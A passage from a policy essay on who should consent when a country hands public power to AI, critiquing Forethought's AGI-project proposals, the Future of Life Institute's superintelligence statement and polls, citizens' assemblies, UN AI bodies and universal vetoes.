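A footnote gives a simple model of the danger that a leader will try to turn the project into an autocracy. If each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to, and four would have to cooperate, the chance is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent, although authoritarian movements often spread from one country to the next. It also assumes that no member can act alone, but the *Forethought series* that includes the note proposes that the United States be in charge day to day, with other countries having meaningful influence over relatively few decisions. If daily control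 were enough to seize the project, only one leader would need the ambition, and the chance would return to 20%.

### Where the 64% comes from

Forethought argues that global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarianism, which it ranks as its most controversial argument. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

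The countries in the footnotes match those surveyed in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). In the first half of 2023, Pew interviewed 3,576 adults in the United States and 27,285 elsewhere. It asked about military rule and about a leader who can make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts. The share who thought at least one of these was a good system ranged from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India.

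But Pew's headline figure for all 24 countries, the median across countries, is 31%, not 64%. Forethought may have reached 64% by weighting each country by its population, in which case India alone would supply more than half of the total. Weighting would also explain how most people could favour such systems when, as The Independent reported, majorities in all but five countries rejected autocracy. A population-weighted figure is a reasonable guide to how a worldwide electorate might think, but it describes a few very large countries much better than it describes the world outside the coalition.

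The answers are also weaker evidence than Forethought needs. People can call a system a good way to govern without wanting it to replace democracy. When Pew asked people an open question about how to improve democracy in their country, hardly anyone proposed abolishing it, and the share reached 1% only in Greece, Israel and Spain. People who like the idea of a strong leader at home may also feel quite differently about a foreign one, which most of them would have under a world government.

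The argument would also justify giving poorer Britons less of a say, which few people would accept. In the United Kingdom, a likely member, 47% of people with incomes below the median supported at least one of the two systems, compared with 27% of the rest. Limits on what the project may do, such as a ban on suspending elections, would address the danger more directly than limits on who may vote.

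### Promises to non-members

Countries outside the coalition would depend on its assurances. Forethought favors offering them partly for defensive reasons, since a country that feared a world government might steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project. But an assurance is credible only if breaking it would hurt whoever gave it. In Forethought's scenario, the project could eventually defeat everyone else combined, so no outsider could punish it for breaking an assurance.

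The promise to renegotiate has the same weakness. Forethought's model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973. The United States led the project but still needed partners whose ground stations and telephone networks connected calls at the other end. A project with superintelligence might not need anyone, so non-members would be wise to secure protection in advance. For example, they could ask to help write the instructions that the AGI must follow and to station inspectors where engineers train it.

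### Whose buy-in?

Other proposals would delay the technology until the public accepts it. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that campaigns on AI risk, published its Statement on Superintelligence (Nolan 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*). The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reported 32,214 signatories soon after the launch.

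The Statement doesn't specify which public must agree, how large a majority counts as strong, or who should measure it. If strong means two thirds, C's 70% is enough for a handover, but A's 60% and the widest electorate's 57% are not. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by one of the signatories, calls for a global consensus, arguing that everyone will share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. Another signatory could have had only American voters in mind, which would fit the Statement equally well.

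The institute's own evidence came from an online survey of 2,000 American adults, reported in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The survey ran from 29 September to 5 October and had a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI and rated reasons for and against developing it. Bryson Gillette classed 64% of them as not bought in, 16% as ambiguous and 16% as bought in.

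The 64% combines two different opinions. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% said that superhuman AI should never exist, while 34% would accept it once someone had confirmed that it could be made safe and controllable. If scientists reached a consensus on safety and the 34% joined those already bought in, support would be 50%. If the ambiguous group joined too, it would be 66%. So even in the country that the institute polled, meeting the scientific condition might not produce strong buy-in, depending on how much support counts as strong.

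Some of the institute's claims go further than the poll supports. In the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), Aguirre complains that no developer has been "asking humanity if this is OK" and adds that the institute did ask, but it polled only residents of the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure counts everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, so it includes people who were unsure and people content to leave the matter to normal business. The institute campaigns for a ban and so had an interest in the result, but Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) encourages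 independent researchers to run more studies.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, raises a different problem in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a recorded debate. He argues that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building large parts of it. Under a ban, he says, some authorised group would have to do that work and would end up with a monopoly, "perhaps a global governmental cartel". Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, however, counts at least a short-term monopoly as an advantage, because it would give the developer time to slow down.

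Tegmark replies that AI needs something like the agency that approves medicines, with independent experts who weigh the benefits and harms of each system. This answers Ball's worry about defining superintelligence in law, since companies would have to show that a powerful system was safe. But Tegmark says the experts would ask whether a product is good for the American people. Such a regulator could approve a system that was good for Americans and bad for everyone else, just as A's referendum approved one that was good only for A.

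### Citizens chosen by lot

A poll records what people think before they know much about a subject. Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose members of the public at random, give them time to hear from experts and argue with each other, and then ask for recommendations. Belgium held one in early 2024, during its presidency of the European Union. Sixty people met over three weekends to discuss the future of AI in Europe, according to Connected by Data's *Options for a Global Citizens Assembly on AI*.

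Cross-border trials have mostly concerned how AI systems should behave. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss the principles chatbots should follow. That year OpenAI also funded vTaiwan's *Recursive Public*, an online trial in which people voted on statements about AI. In the trial's global agenda-setting exercise, at least 70% of participants agreed on 307 of 389 statements, and at least 90% agreed on 171.

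Agreement was much rarer on harder questions. When a group of young people discussed how AI should vary between regions and cultures, only 2 of their 51 statements reached 70%. A group in Taiwan discussed what AI should do when a topic involves both human rights and local laws or customs, and 43 of its 75 statements reached 70%. These counts depend on how people worded the statements, since almost anyone will agree that AI should be safe. They suggest that people in different countries can share a list of priorities and still disagree about who should give way when local values conflict, which is the question A and B need answered.

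None of these trials asked participants to approve or refuse a transfer of public power. The companies also chose the subject and kept the final decision, so participants had democratic input, in Lazar and Pascal's sense, but no democratic control.

Choosing people by lot doesn't settle the boundary either, because someone has to decide which population to draw from. An assembly of 100 people drawn from A, B and C in proportion to their numbers would have 10 members from A, 30 from B and 60 from C, and would probably start with about 57 in favour. If each place sent the same number, support would start at about 53%. The main advantage of an assembly over a referendum is that members could change their minds after discussion. If one supporter in eight did so, support in the first assembly would fall just below half. A member from C, for example, might never have thought about B's hospitals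 until she spent a weekend with someone who depended on one.

Several organisations want to connect assemblies to negotiations between governments. The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* summarises a 2024 study with five possible designs, including one in which citizens would review international AI summits and scientific reports. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* presents a proposal to make public participation a permanent part of global talks. Both would let outsiders make recommendations, but governments could ignore them. A stronger version would require A to reply publicly to each recommendation and wait six months before acting, so that B's government could at least see A's reasons before the handover.

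### What polls ask, and what they leave out

Cross-country polls on AI mostly cover hopes and worries. The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) combines surveys from more than 30 countries and finds that people in Southeast Asia trust their own governments most to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. That may affect how much people want a say elsewhere, since someone who trusts her own government to protect her has less need of a vote in A.

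IE University in Spain came closer to asking about ceding control. In 2021 it asked 2,769 people in 11 countries whether they would give some of their national parliament's seats to an AI system with access to their data. In Europe, 51% were in favour, but this varied by country: 66% of respondents in Spain supported the idea, while 69% in the United Kingdom opposed it. About 75% of the Chinese respondents were in favour, while 60% of the Americans were not.

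These answers show that it is not absurd for voters to want to hand some public power to AI, but they are weak evidence about a real handover. The survey was done before ChatGPT was released. It was about giving an AI system some seats in a parliament where people would presumably keep the rest, and it did not cover making that change permanent. A Spaniard annoyed with her politicians might give an AI system 50 seats for one term and still refuse to give it permanent control of the currency.

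No published survey seems to ask whether foreigners should have a say when a country hands power to AI. In the closest poll, Bryson Gillette asked Americans who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. They most often chose international scientific organisations, followed by national regulators, independent scientific organisations and the companies themselves. This suggests that many Americans would accept a role for foreign experts, but we can't tell from it whether they would accept one for foreign voters.

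A better survey could ask a random half of its respondents to imagine that their own country was voting on a handover that affected its neighbour, and the other half to imagine that the neighbour was voting on one that affected them. If most people in both groups wanted the affected country to have a say, B's claim would have support even from people in A's position. If most of the second group wanted a say but most of the first group refused their neighbour one, the answers would mainly reflect self-interest.

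### A panel and an annual meeting

The United Nations already gives every government some part in discussions of AI. Its advisory body looked at seven major international initiatives outside the UN in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Seven countries belonged to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 countries, about six in ten of the UN's 193 members, belonged to none.

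In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies that partly fill this gap. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual report on the evidence. No more than two may come from the same country. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments and other interested groups. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

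For a country among the 118, the panel may be more useful than the dialogue. B's ministers may have nobody who can judge A's claims about its AI system, and a report by scientists whom A didn't choose would help them ask better questions. No country can supply more than 5% of the panel. But the panel cannot prescribe policy. At the dialogue, B could object to the handover in front of every other government, but A could still go ahead with it. Neither body deals with military AI.

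The panel also can't make anyone disclose information. If A kept its safety tests secret, the panel's 40 scientists would have to write about the system without them. The leading countries can refuse to cooperate, as the United States signalled when it opposed the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

Erman and Furendal (2026), in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, argue that legitimate and effective governance of AI needs both robust legal frameworks and structures that let the people AI affects influence the rules. The UN bodies only begin to meet that standard, because they create no duties. Even the consultation that the Espoo Convention requires for a nuclear plant would give B a stronger right than these bodies do.

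### The cost of a veto

B might conclude that it needs a veto, since A can ignore anything weaker. But if every affected country had a veto, any one of them could block a change. Suppose each country has a 95% chance of accepting a reasonable plan, independently of the others. Three countries would all accept it about 86% of the time. All 193 UN members would accept it about once in 20,000 times. Even if each had a 99% chance of accepting, the plan would pass only about 14% of the time. An electorate as wide as Goodin's would almost never approve anything if every member had a veto.

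Poland tried a rule of this kind. From the middle of the seventeenth century, one member of its parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign governments learned that they could stop a reform by bribing one member, and during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III only one parliament passed any laws. The Poles abolished the veto in 1791, after their neighbours had begun to divide up the country.

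A veto also lets its holder demand payment for consent. On the earlier figures, the handover would save A $5 billion a year and cost B $2 billion. B could reasonably ask for $2 billion without a veto, but with one it could hold out for nearly all of the $5 billion. If distant country D also had a veto, it could demand payment despite having nothing at stake.

Refusal can also lead to deaths. Suppose A's old grid causes blackouts that kill 200 people a year and the AI system would prevent them. A ten-year veto would then lead to 2,000 deaths. That is fewer than the 6,000 expected deaths in C from a severe failure, but a thirty-year veto would lead to just as many. B could lift its veto sooner if the system proved reliable elsewhere.

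Vetoes protect whatever happens without an agreement, which is not always the cautious course. Giving every country a veto over a handover would keep people in charge of A's grid, but giving every country a veto over a ban on superintelligence would let the country most confident of building it first block the ban and continue. Anyone who supports a veto for all should therefore say which decision it applies to, since that choice may favour one side.

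A narrower veto would do less harm. B could refuse only the terms that make the handover permanent, and A could still give the AI system a contract that A could cancel. If the system worked as A hoped, A would still prevent most of the 200 deaths a year, and B would keep the protection it cares about most. B could also demand less in return for its consent, because A could proceed without that consent on slightly worse terms.

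The two countries would have to agree on whether a contract was revocable in practice, because a right to cancel can become useless if nobody remembers how to do the work, as the example of the ministry with too few clerks showed. They could test this by switching the system off for one weekend a year and letting their engineers run the grid. If the engineers struggled, A would have to hire and train more of them before it gave the system more tasks.
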